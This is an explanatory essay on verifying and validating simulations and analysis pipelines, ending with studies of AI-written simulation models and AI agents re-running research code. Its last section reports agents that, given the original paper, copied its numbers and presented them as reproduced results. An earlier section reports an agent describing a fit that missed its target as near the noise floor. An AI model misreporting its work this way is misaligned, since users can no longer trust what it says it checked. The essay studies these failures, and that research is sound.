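The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by starting with the answer. The tester chooses a solution, works out what problem it would solve, and gives that problem to the code. Consider a metal rod one unit long, with its left end held at 0 degrees and its right end insulated. If T is the temperature and q is the heating at each point, in suitable units, the steady temperature satisfies the first line below:

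```
Equation:            T''(x) + q(x) = 0
Chosen solution:     T(x) = 100 sin(πx/2)
Heating it requires: q(x) = 25π² sin(πx/2)
```

Differentiating the chosen solution twice gives −25π² sin(πx/2), so the heating, called the source term, must be 25π² sin(πx/2). The tester enters this heating and the conditions at the two ends. The code should then return the chosen temperatures, including 100 degrees at the insulated end.

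Verification checks only the mathematics, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build such a heater. *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (Roache, 2019) uses one chosen solution to test codes for two different equations, deriving a new source term for each. It then repeats the exercise with a solution that Roache calls unrealistic but equally valuable.

### What the error should do as the grid gets finer

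The code won't return exactly 100 on any practical grid, so the tester checks how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. A method has order of accuracy p if its error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing raised to the power p. Halving the spacing divides the error by about two for a first-order method and about four for a second-order one. The tester compares the order observed in the results with the order expected from mathematical analysis of the method.

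The table below gives the temperature at the insulated end from two versions of a code for the rod. Both use the same second-order method inside the rod. No heat passes through the insulated end, so the temperature must level off there. One version enforces this with a second-order rule, while the other uses a first-order rule that sets the temperature at the last point equal to its neighbour's.

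| Pieces in the rod | Second-order rule at the end | Error | First-order rule at the end | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 101.30 | 1.30 | 70.45 | −29.55 |
| 8 | 100.32 | 0.32 | 84.90 | −15.10 |
| 16 | 100.08 | 0.08 | 92.37 | −7.63 |

Both versions run cleanly and both approach 100, so a tester who only checked that the error was shrinking would pass both. But the error falls by a factor of four in the first version and by a factor of two in the second. The weak rule applies at a single point, yet the error halfway along the rod also falls by only about a factor of two. Roache reports similar cases from groundwater codes, including one in which a first-order error in a single corner cell made the whole calculation first-order.

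A first-order rule isn't necessarily a bug. Roache would still accept the second version as verified, but only as a first-order code. If its manual describes it as second-order accurate, either the code or the manual is wrong.

Roache and a colleague first used the method in the 1980s on about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that another program had written. He argues that nobody could have checked that code by reading it, but that the grid test verified it convincingly. He doesn't count reading code as verification at all, since every author has read their own code and it "does not prove a thing". That is too harsh a view of checking in general, because a reader can find a misinterpreted question that no grid test would expose. But a measured order of accuracy is much better evidence that the code solves its equations than a reader's impression is.

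NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that users can measure a program's order of accuracy without seeing its source code. With a manufactured solution, they can do this only if the program accepts an arbitrary source term. Otherwise, as Roy notes, someone has to modify the code.

The test also covers only the parts of the code that the chosen problem uses. In *A Manufactured Solution for Verifying CFD Boundary Conditions Part II* (2005), the test grids were skewed and uneven, and a lower order of accuracy than expected revealed a coding mistake that would have been undetectable on a grid of regular rectangular cells. Other mistakes appear only at certain settings; for example, a program may be correct only when some parameter is a whole number.

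### How wrong is this particular run?

A verified code can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid. The better version of the rod code was 1.3 degrees off when the rod was divided into four pieces. Solution verification estimates the numerical error of an individual run, and engineers have to repeat it whenever a simulation differs significantly from earlier ones.

In a real problem, nobody knows the exact solution, so engineers run the same simulation on three grids. Let f1 be the result on the finest grid, with spacing h, and let f2 and f3 be the results on grids that are r and r² times coarser. If the error is proportional to the spacing to the power p, then for some constant g:

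```
f1 = exact + g·h^p
f2 = exact + g·(r·h)^p
f3 = exact + g·(r²·h)^p
```

Subtracting one result from another removes the unknown exact value. Dividing f3 − f2 by f2 − f1 then removes g and h as well, leaving r^p. This gives the observed order and an estimate of the exact value:

```
p = ln((f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)) / ln r
exact ≈ f1 + (f1 − f2) / (r^p − 1)
```

Suppose the spacing halves each time, so r = 2, and the results from coarse to fine are 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01. The differences, 0.12 and 0.03, have a ratio of 4, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The estimated exact value is 1.01 − 0.03/3 = 1.00. This method is called Richardson extrapolation after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it on hand-calculated stresses in a masonry dam.

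If the finest grid had given 0.98 instead of 1.01, the differences would be 0.12 and 0.06. The observed order would then be 1, and the estimate would be 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92. An observed order of 1 is a warning sign for a method that should be second-order. The cause might be a first-order boundary condition, as in the rod, or a grid that is still too coarse for the formula to apply.

People sometimes report the difference between results on two grids as if it were the error, which Roy shows can be misleading. A 5% difference corresponds to an error of about 0.7% for a third-order method on grids that differ by a factor of 2, but about 9% for a first-order method on grids that differ by a factor of 1.5.

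Roache's Grid Convergence Index corrects for this and adds a safety factor:

```
GCI = F · |f2 − f1| / (|f1| · (r^p − 1))
```

He recommends F = 1.25 for careful studies on at least three grids, and F = 3 when there are only two. For the results above, the index is 1.2% with three grids. With only the two finest grids and an assumed order of 2, it would be 3.0%. No safety factor is reliable if all the grids are too coarse, because the error then doesn't follow the simple pattern that the formulas are based on.

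Each quantity needs its own estimate because quantities such as a wing's lift and drag can converge at different rates. Rounding also adds numerical error, as does stopping a solver before it has finished. Roy advises keeping both errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error when measuring the order of accuracy.

### Fitting the data or predicting it

Suppose the engineers don't know how much heat leaks through the rod's insulation. They adjust the leakage in the simulation until the simulated temperature matches the thermometer reading. This is calibration, and it is often necessary, but the match doesn't validate the model because the engineers chose the leakage to produce it. To validate the model, they could double the heating, predict the new temperature without changing the leakage, and then compare the prediction with a measurement.

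When new experiments are impossible, modellers can calibrate a model on part of the existing data and test it on the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that this often fails in practice. The model usually doesn't match the test data well enough, so the modellers adjust it again, which leaves them no unused data for a test.

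Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked forecasts from models of this kind against what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Some had been calibrated on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. More generally, such forecasts fail because the model was wrong about how the system works or because conditions changed in ways nobody expected. Five cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that a model's fit to past data may be weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

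Engineers also have to decide what counts as a match. Oberkampf and Trucano criticise the common practice of plotting simulated and measured values on a graph, which usually leaves out numerical error and measurement uncertainty, and declaring that the values generally agree. They recommend a validation metric, a number that measures the disagreement and accounts for both the error and the uncertainty.

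Freitas (2010) describes ASME's work on this problem, which includes three successive policies on reporting numerical uncertainty in one of its journals and a committee called V&V 20. The committee's standard starts with the difference E between the simulated and measured values. It then combines the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement, which in the simplest case are independent:

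```
E = simulated − measured
u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)
```

The error due to the model itself probably lies between E − u and E + u. If the simulation gives 104 degrees and the thermometer reads 100, E is 4 degrees. If the uncertainties are 1 degree for the numerical solution, 2 for the inputs and 3 for the thermometer, u is √(1² + 2² + 3²), or about 3.7 degrees. The model therefore probably overestimates the temperature by between 0.3 and 7.7 degrees.

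With a thermometer that is uncertain by 10 degrees, the range would run from about 6 degrees too cold to 14 too hot. Because the 4-degree difference would be well within the uncertainty, a careless engineer could report that the model agrees with the data. A model can pass a poor experiment more easily, but passing is then weaker evidence that the model is right. Measurements can also be wrong. Roache notes that wind-tunnel results sometimes differ between tunnels and between runs in the same tunnel.

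### How far a validation reaches

Roache argues that nobody can validate a code itself, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. His example is a code that treats air as incompressible. That assumption works for many slow flows, but in dynamic stall, when a wing loses lift during a rapid movement, compression matters at surprisingly low speeds. Roache has some sympathy for a user who misses this, but none for one who applies the code to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20. The code may solve its equations correctly in all these cases, and its output may give no sign that the equations no longer apply.

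Engineers sometimes need a simulation because they can't test the real thing, such as the failure of a full-size containment building at a nuclear power plant. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend a hierarchy of experiments that starts with single physical effects and simple parts and moves up to larger combinations. This helps locate errors, but it can't rule out an effect that appears only in the complete system. Engineers still have to use judgement to get from the largest test to the real building.

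### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean establishing that something is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside can affect the result. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for instance, needs data on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure this only in some places.

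It is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its predictions match observations, since different models can produce the same output. For example, if a person says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home," finding her at home the next day doesn't prove that it is raining.

They accept that comparing a code's results with an exact solution is a critical step in developing the code. But they argue that people build numerical models for problems that have no exact solution, and that the code is no longer verified for those problems. Manufactured solutions weaken this objection, since a tester can make one for the full equations instead of a simplified version. They don't fully answer it, because the real problem will still differ from the manufactured one.

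In a scathing reply, Roache writes that Oreskes and colleagues have no concept of "error tolerance, or of range of applicability, or of common sense", and that technical terms needn't keep their dictionary meanings. When engineers call a simulation of the rod validated, they mean that its errors were acceptable under the conditions tested. This claim is compatible with everything Oreskes and colleagues say about truth.

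The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Oberkampf and Trucano agree that no one can prove a physical model correct and that engineers can assess only the cases they test. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model to varying degrees, and they would describe its performance as excellent, good, fair or poor. Rykiel (1996) found similar confusion in ecology, where some modellers considered validation essential and others impossible.

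Their remaining disagreement matters most when a model is used far outside tested conditions. Oreskes and colleagues discuss, for example, the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where a model would have to predict how the site behaves over a very long time. An engineer can double the heating of a rod and measure the result, but nobody can wait long enough to check a prediction about the mountain. Calling such a model "validated" could give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, likewise argue that engineers can carry out verification with high confidence but that validation is the major bottleneck.

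Engineers use credibility standards to rate a simulation on several factors rather than give it a single verdict. Under the 2008 version of NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, assessors rate eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, input quality and the qualifications of the people involved. Whether the ratings are good enough depends on the decision the simulation will inform. A simulation accurate to within 8 degrees may be fine for comparing two early designs but not for approving a part that fails 5 degrees above its predicted temperature.

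### The same checks for other programs

The engineers' distinctions apply to any executable artifact, including the shop's program for average spending.

| What to compare | For a simulation | For the shop's program |
|---|---|---|
| Code with stated model | Does the code recover a manufactured solution at the expected order? | Does the code find the right median for invented orders and refunds? |
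| Stated model with world | Does it predict measurements that nobody used for calibration? | Do the sales records match what customers paid? |
| Result with intended use | Is the error small enough for this decision, under these conditions? | Does the median answer the question the manager has to decide? |

To manufacture a solution for the shop, a tester could choose customer totals of 90, 140 and 300, split them into orders and refunds, and add some duplicate addresses. The program should print 140. The same method works for analyses that are harder to check by hand. If a program estimates how much a discount increases spending, the tester can invent customers who spend exactly 10 more when they get the discount and see whether the program reports 10. A correct result would show that the code can recover an effect of this kind, but not that the discount caused the real customers to spend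 more.

Errors can cancel here too. Suppose the shop had orders of 100, 120, 200 and 300 and a refund of 60, for revenue of 660. A program that misses the order of 120 and adds the refund instead of subtracting it also gets 660, which matches the bank's records. The match would give the manager false confidence in both the data and the code, though a test on invented orders would probably expose the refund error.

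Even if the records and the code are right, the manager still has to use the result for a suitable purpose. She can't tell from a median of 140 whether the shop took enough money to pay the rent.

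## Where do AI-written simulations go wrong?

An AI agent can now build a working simulation of a production line in about two minutes. To find out how often such a model is right, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to two real production lines. An agent read a short description of each system and built a model in SimuLean, a simulator the researchers had designed for AI agents. The agent mostly used commands that place machines, connect them and set their speeds, so it rarely had to write code.

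Before the main runs, the researchers built a reference model for each task and set the criteria for a correct answer. The line's output and each machine's utilization had to be within 5% of the reference, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. Because these simulations use random numbers, they ran each model 100 times and required the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the reference to lie entirely within the margin.

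Claude Opus 5.5 built a correct model in 93 of 108 attempts, or 86%. Two of the 15 failed attempts ran out of tokens. The other 13 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

### Thirty silent errors

The study also includes attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and attempts with some of SimuLean's features switched off. Of all 243 attempts, 207 were correct, six ran out of tokens and 30 were silent errors.

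| Mistake | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as busy during a break | 15 | The operator seemed busy 94% of the time instead of 88% |
| Doubled a demand that had already doubled | 9 | The model simulated twice the intended demand |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 | In two models, output was 60 times too low |
| Added a priority rule nobody had asked for | 2 | Jobs went through in a different order |
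| Handled a forklift differently from the description | 1 | The model followed a different procedure |

In the most common error, the agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but didn't stop the operator. If the break interrupted a part, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator counted the break as work. The line's output was still correct, so a manager who looked only at output would have no reason to suspect a problem.

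The doubled demand is partly due to the request, which Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class as ambiguous. The agents were told that demand had doubled, but the model they were given already included the increase. They doubled it again in all nine attempts, and none of them asked what the request meant. Excluding that task, Opus was right in 93 of 102 attempts, or 91%.

Some errors matter only for certain uses. Two of the models treated minutes as hours but still found the best way to divide storage space between the machines. A manager could have used them to choose a layout but not to promise a delivery date.

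SimuLean automatically checks that each model builds and runs, and this check blocked none of the agents' models. The researchers also planted 45 faults, such as wrong routes and capacities, in correct models. The check rejected only four, all missing connections that stopped the line.

The researchers also wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, for example that no items disappear and that nobody works at a stopped machine. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors, but also 21 of the 207 correct models. The stopped-machine check caught all 15 operator errors with no false alarms, but the researchers wrote it after seeing that error. None of the checks caught the doubled demand, the wrong units or the added rule, because those models behaved consistently but simulated a different factory from the one intended.

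The comparison with the reference models determined what counted as an error, so it exposed all 30 errors by definition, and no other check found them all. The comparison also missed 13 of the 45 planted faults, so some of the 207 models counted as correct may contain mistakes that barely affect the measured results.

### Code from scratch, and an expert's mistake

On six of the tasks, Opus also wrote models from scratch with SimPy, a Python library for this kind of simulation. All 18 SimPy models were correct, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, and they took about 40,000 tokens each instead of 1.5 million. All three SimuLean failures were due to the operator error. The SimPy instructions made that error unlikely by defining "busy" as working on a part, so the clearer definition may explain the whole difference in correctness.

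SimuLean's developers have already tested features such as vehicles, breakdowns and shifts, and that testing covers every model that uses them, while a SimPy program is new code that someone has to review. An engineer can also watch a SimuLean model run as a 3D factory.

The welding workshop mentioned earlier was a much larger test. It makes steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines, using overhead cranes, a welding robot and 13 operators. Experts had already modelled it in FlexSim, a commercial simulator, in a study that Pernas-Álvarez co-wrote. In their model, the joints for one foundation took an average of 4.84 working days.

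Opus built three SimPy models of the workshop from a 2,400-word description. In these models, the simulated work took 5.11 to 5.14 days, about 6% longer than in the experts' model. A slip in one of Opus's models couldn't explain why all three were slower by nearly the same amount, so the researchers checked the experts' model stage by stage. They found that it reserved a crane in the wrong section of the building when workers fitted certain parts together.

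With the crane corrected, the experts' model gave a result of 4.98 days. Opus then built nine more models from a corrected description, three in SimPy and six in SimuLean, and all nine came within 0.4% of that figure. Before the correction, the agent had only approximated the rules in some of the SimuLean models that came closest to the published result. Anyone checking the models against that result would have preferred these to models that followed the rules more literally.

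The close agreement is not fully independent, because Pernas-Álvarez prepared the description from the experts' model. The description's final version also changed two rules for moving materials to match that model. The corrections made the experts' model slower but the agent's models faster, so the crane probably doesn't explain all of the original gap. None of the figures comes from a working workshop.

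### Reproducing the past

Without a second model, people can test a simulation against records of what happened. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, call this a history check and show how a program can pass it perfectly and still give wrong answers. In their example, a language model wrote a simulator of loan applications in which every recorded applicant had taken exactly one day to fill in a form. A simplified version of its fault is:

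```
days_on_form = row["days_on_form"]
form_finished = start + 1
```

The program reads each applicant's time but ignores it and always adds one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome because one day was the right value in all of those cases. But when someone asked what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, the program's answer was a day late. The error also affected other applicants waiting for the same staff.

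Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch, a tool for deciding whether to trust a simulator's answer to a particular "what if" question. A language model first turns the question into a precise change, such as a new duration for one applicant, and Vouch checks that the change makes sense for the records. It then runs the history check, followed by small tests of the same kind of change. For the loan program, it adds an hour to another applicant's form. That applicant's results should change, but earlier events should not. These tests check metamorphic relations, so Vouch doesn't need the right answer.

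Some questions involve changing the probability that a case takes a given route. So that these questions had exact answers, the researchers recorded the random number behind every decision. Suppose a case goes to a second review if its number is below 0.5, and its number is 0.4. If the probability of a second review falls to 0.3, the case must skip that review. On one such question, six programs returned the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds, but the correct answer was 207,014. Vouch rejected their answers because another case that should have switched routes had not.

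Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 wrote 62 programs for the main test, using a general coding agent and two platforms for generating simulators. The programs covered loans, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations, and 277 of their 6,352 answers were wrong.

| How the programs were made | Wrong answers | Left after the history check | Left after Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTF-Tools, in a revised version | 243 | 202 | 0 |
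| DEVS-Gen | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 277 | 207 | 5 |

Vouch accepted answers for 80.1% of program-question pairs. It also rejected 430 of the correct answers, or about 7%. Almost all of its gain over the history check came from OTF-Tools, and most of the wrong answers involved changed probabilities. General tests not aimed at the requested change left 205 wrong answers, so Vouch's success depended on people writing the right tests for each kind of change.

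Letting a language model run the program was not a good substitute. When Haiku judged answers and could run the programs itself, it did so in only 42% of cases and decided the rest by reading.

Vouch was little help once the rules changed. The researchers added one worker to a team and used the old programs to answer questions about new records. Every program failed the history check, so Vouch rejected all the answers, including the roughly half that were right (47% were wrong). A simpler check compared each program's answer with one that Haiku had worked out by reading the rules and records. It accepted answers to 47% of the questions, and none of them was wrong. When the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning, Vouch accepted 72% of the answers, again with none wrong.

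Real businesses would find Vouch harder to use, because their records don't include a random number for every decision. Claude models also helped write the reference simulator, so it could contain the same misinterpretation as the programs under test. The researchers reduced this risk by having other agents work out a sample of answers from the documents alone.

### A motor that creates energy

Physical models can also match the available data for the wrong reasons. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of five devices and measurements of their behaviour. They asked the agents to model each device in Modelica, a language in which engineers build models from components such as springs, motors and coils. Four of the devices were simulations, with random noise added to the measurements, and the fifth was a real switching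 magnet.

For the simulated devices, a model passed if its typical difference from the measurements was at most √2 (about 1.41) times the noise. If the noise has size σ and the model's own error has size b, the expected squared difference is σ² + b². The test therefore accepts models whose own error is no larger than the noise.

One model of a battery-driven motor passed easily, with an error of 1.03 times the noise, and also passed five experiments the agent had never seen. But over 20 seconds, the simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is physically impossible.

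The error was in how the agent connected the electrical and mechanical sides of the motor. If i is the current and ω the motor's speed, the model contains these equations:

```
L · di/dt = U − R·i − ke·ω
torque    = kt·i
```

U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L a property of the coil called inductance. For this kind of motor, ke and kt are the same constant, but the agent fitted them separately and got 0.614 and 1.158. If U, R, L and ke all shrink by the same factor, the first equation still gives the same current. The torque doesn't change either, so no one could detect the mistake by measuring current and speed. The motor's electrical input is ke·ω·i and its mechanical output is kt·i·ω, so the fitted values make the output about 1.89 times the input (1.158/0.614).

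Comparing the two powers reveals the error without new measurements. Modelica's standard motor component prevents it by using one constant in both equations. Of the 68 models with such a coupling, 64 used that component, and only the model with this error created energy.

### Fits that weren't close enough

Much more often, agents delivered models that didn't fit their data. Frochte and Schmidt graded 138 attempts at the simulated devices by the nine language models that had succeeded at least once, and 85 passed. In 40 of the 53 failures, the delivered model missed the threshold even on the data the agent had fitted it to. In 38 of those 40, the errors the agent reported were large enough to show this. One agent reported an error of 0.858 amperes when the noise was 0.5, and described its errors as "at or just above the noise floor".

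The agents knew the noise level but not the threshold. In a follow-up on cases where two of the models had often failed, agents succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts when told the threshold and in none of nine when not told. Agents that were told the threshold but still missed it no longer described the fit as close to the noise.

Agents based on different models sometimes made the same mistake. In a problem about a sled attached to a spring, eight attempts using models from four companies all got the mass wrong by about 2.5%. The force on the sled changed in sudden steps, but the agents joined the recorded values with straight lines, which turned each step into a ramp. Because their answers agreed, comparing them would have made the wrong mass seem correct.

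Frochte and Schmidt also tested whether models stayed accurate when the device changed, much as Vouch does. They fitted a purely statistical model, which represented none of the device's parts, to measurements of a damped weight on a spring. It passed the original experiments and five new ones. But when they increased the weight or the spring's stiffness by half, the model's error was more than 200 times the noise. The agents' models passed once the same change was made to their corresponding component. On the sled, where the data didn't fully determine the friction, only 6 of 19 models passed every changed experiment.

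For the magnet, the measurements came from a laboratory and there was no reference model. An attempt succeeded if it matched nine features, including how quickly the magnet closed and released, and 14 of 35 did. The magnet's builder also rated graphs of the models' behaviour without knowing which AI had produced each model. Five of the seven models that the builder considered not good overall had passed the nine-feature test.

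Behaviour alone also didn't show which models would be useful for the next design. Two models performed about equally well, but one used dimensions close to the real magnet's, while the other used lengths and areas that matched no part of it. The builder would adapt the first to a new shape but would have to refit the second.

### A specification between request and code

A person may find a misreading more easily if the AI describes the simulation in writing before it is built. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (Monks, Harper and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for diagrams of queues. One language model describes the diagram in words, and another turns the description into a structured list of activities, staff, times and routes. Ordinary software then builds the simulation from the list by fixed rules, so the same list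 always produces the same simulation.

One diagram shows a call centre that receives 100 calls an hour. After an operator answers, 40% of callers go on to a nurse and 60% leave. A nurse spends an average of 15 minutes on each call, so the 40 calls an hour create 10 hours of work for the centre's 11 nurses. If the AI swapped the percentages, the nurses would have 15 hours of work every hour and their queue would keep growing.

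A software check that the two percentages add up to 100 would miss the swap, because the total is still 100. A nurse or manager could spot the mistake in a table or a redrawn diagram without reading code. Monks and colleagues likewise distinguish a specification that is valid in form from one that represents the intended system.

The system produced the expected simulation in 388 of 400 attempts on eight diagrams. Most errors came from misreading the diagrams, especially hand-drawn ones in which routes looped back to an earlier activity. The second step, which turns a correct description into the structured list, worked in every test. The researchers ran the tests without human review, so the study doesn't show how many errors a person would have caught. They also didn't compare the system with an AI writing the code directly.

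The specification can describe only fairly simple queues. It can't yet express work schedules or priorities, so a person couldn't have used it to check the break or the priority rule that the factory agents got wrong.

Software can also check a specification's logic. In *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig, 2026), a language model describes a system's behaviour as plain statements, such as "if the machine is idle and a job arrives, it becomes busy". A separate request produces conditions the behaviour should meet. A language model translates both into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a situation where all the statements are true but a condition is false. If it finds one, the statements don't guarantee the condition, and the language model must revise them.

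The solver first checks that the statements don't contradict each other, because any condition follows logically from contradictory statements. But the statements and the conditions come from the same description, so the same misreading can affect both. The translation also drops details. In an example by Vasa and colleagues, a machine becomes busy for two units of time, but the formula records only that it becomes busy. If the AI had written 20 instead of two, the formula would be the same and the check would still pass.

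### The comparison with reality

The distinctions from engineering help to sort these failures by what each model should have matched.

| What didn't match | Examples | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|
| The code and the stated model | The operator working through a break; the loan program ignoring durations | Reference models, or tests of the stated rules |
| The stated model and the real system | Magnet models whose dimensions match no real part | Laboratory measurements and the builder's judgement |
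| The question and its intended use | Demand doubled a second time | Comparison with what the researchers had meant |

The simulated motor that created energy resulted from an error in the stated model too, although the "real system" in that case was another simulation. The incorrect crane simulation shows that experts' code can also depart from the intended model.

Most of the evidence is about whether the code matches the stated model, which researchers can check against an answer prepared in advance. Factory and queue models jump from event to event and have no grid to refine, and the Modelica agents used an existing program to solve their equations. So these results don't show how well agents write their own solvers for fluid flow or stress.

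Researchers have hardly measured how well AI-written models match real systems. The magnet is the only physical device in these studies. The other models had to agree with a simulation or a set of calculated answers, which a model can do even if it and the reference both leave out something important about the world.

Another experiment by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggests how much such an omission could matter. They simulated two driverless vehicles carrying parts through narrow aisles. When they assumed fixed travel times, parts took an average of 787 seconds to get through the system. When a physics engine moved the vehicles and let them block each other, the average was 983 seconds. An agent's model that assumed fixed travel times would have passed a check against a reference model that made the same assumption. Both averages came from simulations, and nobody timed real vehicles.

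## What does re-running a whole analysis pipeline establish?

A company's monthly report or a scientific study usually comes from a pipeline, a series of programs that load, clean and analyse the raw data, then write up the results. Re-running the whole pipeline tests its computational reproducibility, meaning whether the original data and code give the original results. A successful re-run shows that no step is missing and that the results don't depend on one person's computer. Like a run of a single program, it doesn't show that the data were accurate or that the method suited the question.

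### The parts of a pipeline

Suppose the shop manager wants a report on customer spending every month. The agent should hand over seven things:

| Part | In the shop's pipeline | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data with checksums | The original order, refund and customer files, with a hash of each | Somebody edits or replaces a file and nobody notices |
| Scripted steps | Code that deletes old addresses and subtracts refunds | A correction made by hand that nobody else can repeat |
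| Pinned environment | The exact versions of Python and pandas | An update changes the result or stops the program |
| Seeds | The starting number for any random sampling | Results that shift from run to run |
| Workflow file | The order of the steps and the files each one needs | A step that runs too early or uses an out-of-date file |
| Provenance record | The code version and input hashes behind each output | Nobody can tell which version produced a number |
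| Generated report | Text with numbers filled in from the output files | Copying and rounding mistakes |

The workflow file could be as short as this one, for a tool called Make:

```
clean.csv: orders.csv refunds.csv customers.csv clean.py
	python clean.py

summary.json: clean.csv analyse.py
	python analyse.py

report.html: summary.json template.html report.py
	python report.py
```

The first two lines mean that `clean.csv` depends on the three original files and on `clean.py`, and that running `clean.py` creates it. If the agent corrects the sign of the refund in `clean.py`, the command `make report.html` reruns all three programs. Without the workflow file, the agent might rerun only `report.py` and send the manager a new report with the old numbers.

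A checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed, and a fixed seed makes random steps repeatable, but neither shows that the result is right. A refund file with the wrong sign will match its checksum every month. A different seed might also give a noticeably different result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of vaccine misinformation on Facebook in which three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 for the same quantity. Fixing the seed could hide this variation, so it's worth trying several seeds before choosing one for the record.

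Even well-prepared research often lacks some of these parts. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) compared tables from 23 software engineering papers with what the papers' own code and data produced. It found 20 mismatches in 13 of the papers, although reviewers had certified every paper's code and data as reusable. In nine cases, the public code or data differed from what was used for the paper, a difference that a provenance record would have made easier to spot. Another nine were copying or rounding errors, such as 1.15 in a table where the data gave 0.15. A generated report would have prevented most of these. The other two were mistakes in the code or data.

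### How much research code still runs?

Many researchers share their work as Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code, its output and text. The author can run the pieces of code in any order, so a notebook may display results that running it from top to bottom can't reproduce. Pimentel and colleagues collected more than 860,000 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 24% ran to the end, according to *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), and only 4% gave the same output as before, according to *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026).

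Many of those notebooks were prototypes or teaching exercises, but notebooks from published research can fail even more often. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports that 1,203 of about 15,800 notebooks, or 7.6%, finished without an error. Of those that finished, 879 (73%) gave the original results.

In the published version of the 2021 paper, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) report running more than 9,000 archived files written in R, a language for statistics. In a clean environment, 74% of the files failed. They then used software to remove file locations that existed only on the author's computer, standardise the text encoding and load missing libraries. *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records, notes that 56% still failed after these changes.

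A failed re-run is weak evidence against the original finding. A script that stops today because a library has disappeared may have given the right answer ten years ago, but nobody can use it to check that answer without repairing it first. Some of the repair can be automatic. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) presents software that builds a container, a package holding the code and the software it needs, for notebooks from 116 research repositories, and reports that the notebooks ran more reliably.

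AI agents can create the same problem in new projects. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tests whether projects by Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini run on a clean machine with only the libraries that the agent listed. A project fails if anyone has to add a library or fix a bug. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) finds that agents can often repair a project until it works but still list the wrong libraries, omitting some that the code needs and including some that it doesn't.

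If an agent installs a library to get past an error and forgets to list it as a dependency, the program will keep working on the agent's own machine however often the agent re-runs it, so the agent can easily miss the mistake. The program will fail on the manager's computer, which doesn't have the library. Running the project once in a fresh container before delivery would catch the omission.

### Agents that re-run other people's studies

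Agents can also repair and re-run old research code. Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. In a typical task, the agent has to run a study's code to find a number from a table or the highest value in a chart. The researchers first ran the code three times and kept only results that matched the paper every time. They also removed titles, authors' names and stored results from the files.

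Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Many of the archives lacked libraries or used file paths from the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, even with extra instructions on repairs.

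The 93.4% measures the agent's performance and is little evidence of how reproducible social science is, because the researchers had already excluded results that they couldn't reproduce. It also suggests that many of the broken scripts in the older studies are now easy to repair.

Removing the papers' titles and authors probably made the test a better measure of the agents' ability. On 54 social science tasks from an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex both got everything right when they could see this information. Without it, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or inferred some of the answers instead of calculating them.

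### When the checker can see the expected answer

Ten of the 221 tasks couldn't be answered because the necessary data weren't public. One study of cheating in online surveys had used an American and a German sample but shared only the German data. When the task was to find the share of Americans who cheated, the right response was "No Data", which the agent had instructions to give if the data were missing.

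Each agent attempted these ten tasks three times and gave the right answer in all 30 attempts. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the original paper in the folder. Claude Code recognised the missing data in only 19 of 30 attempts (63.3%) and Codex in 27 (90%). In the other attempts, they tended to take a number from the paper and report it as if they had reproduced it. This problem would not be visible in the average score, because having the paper slightly raised both agents' scores over all 221 tasks.

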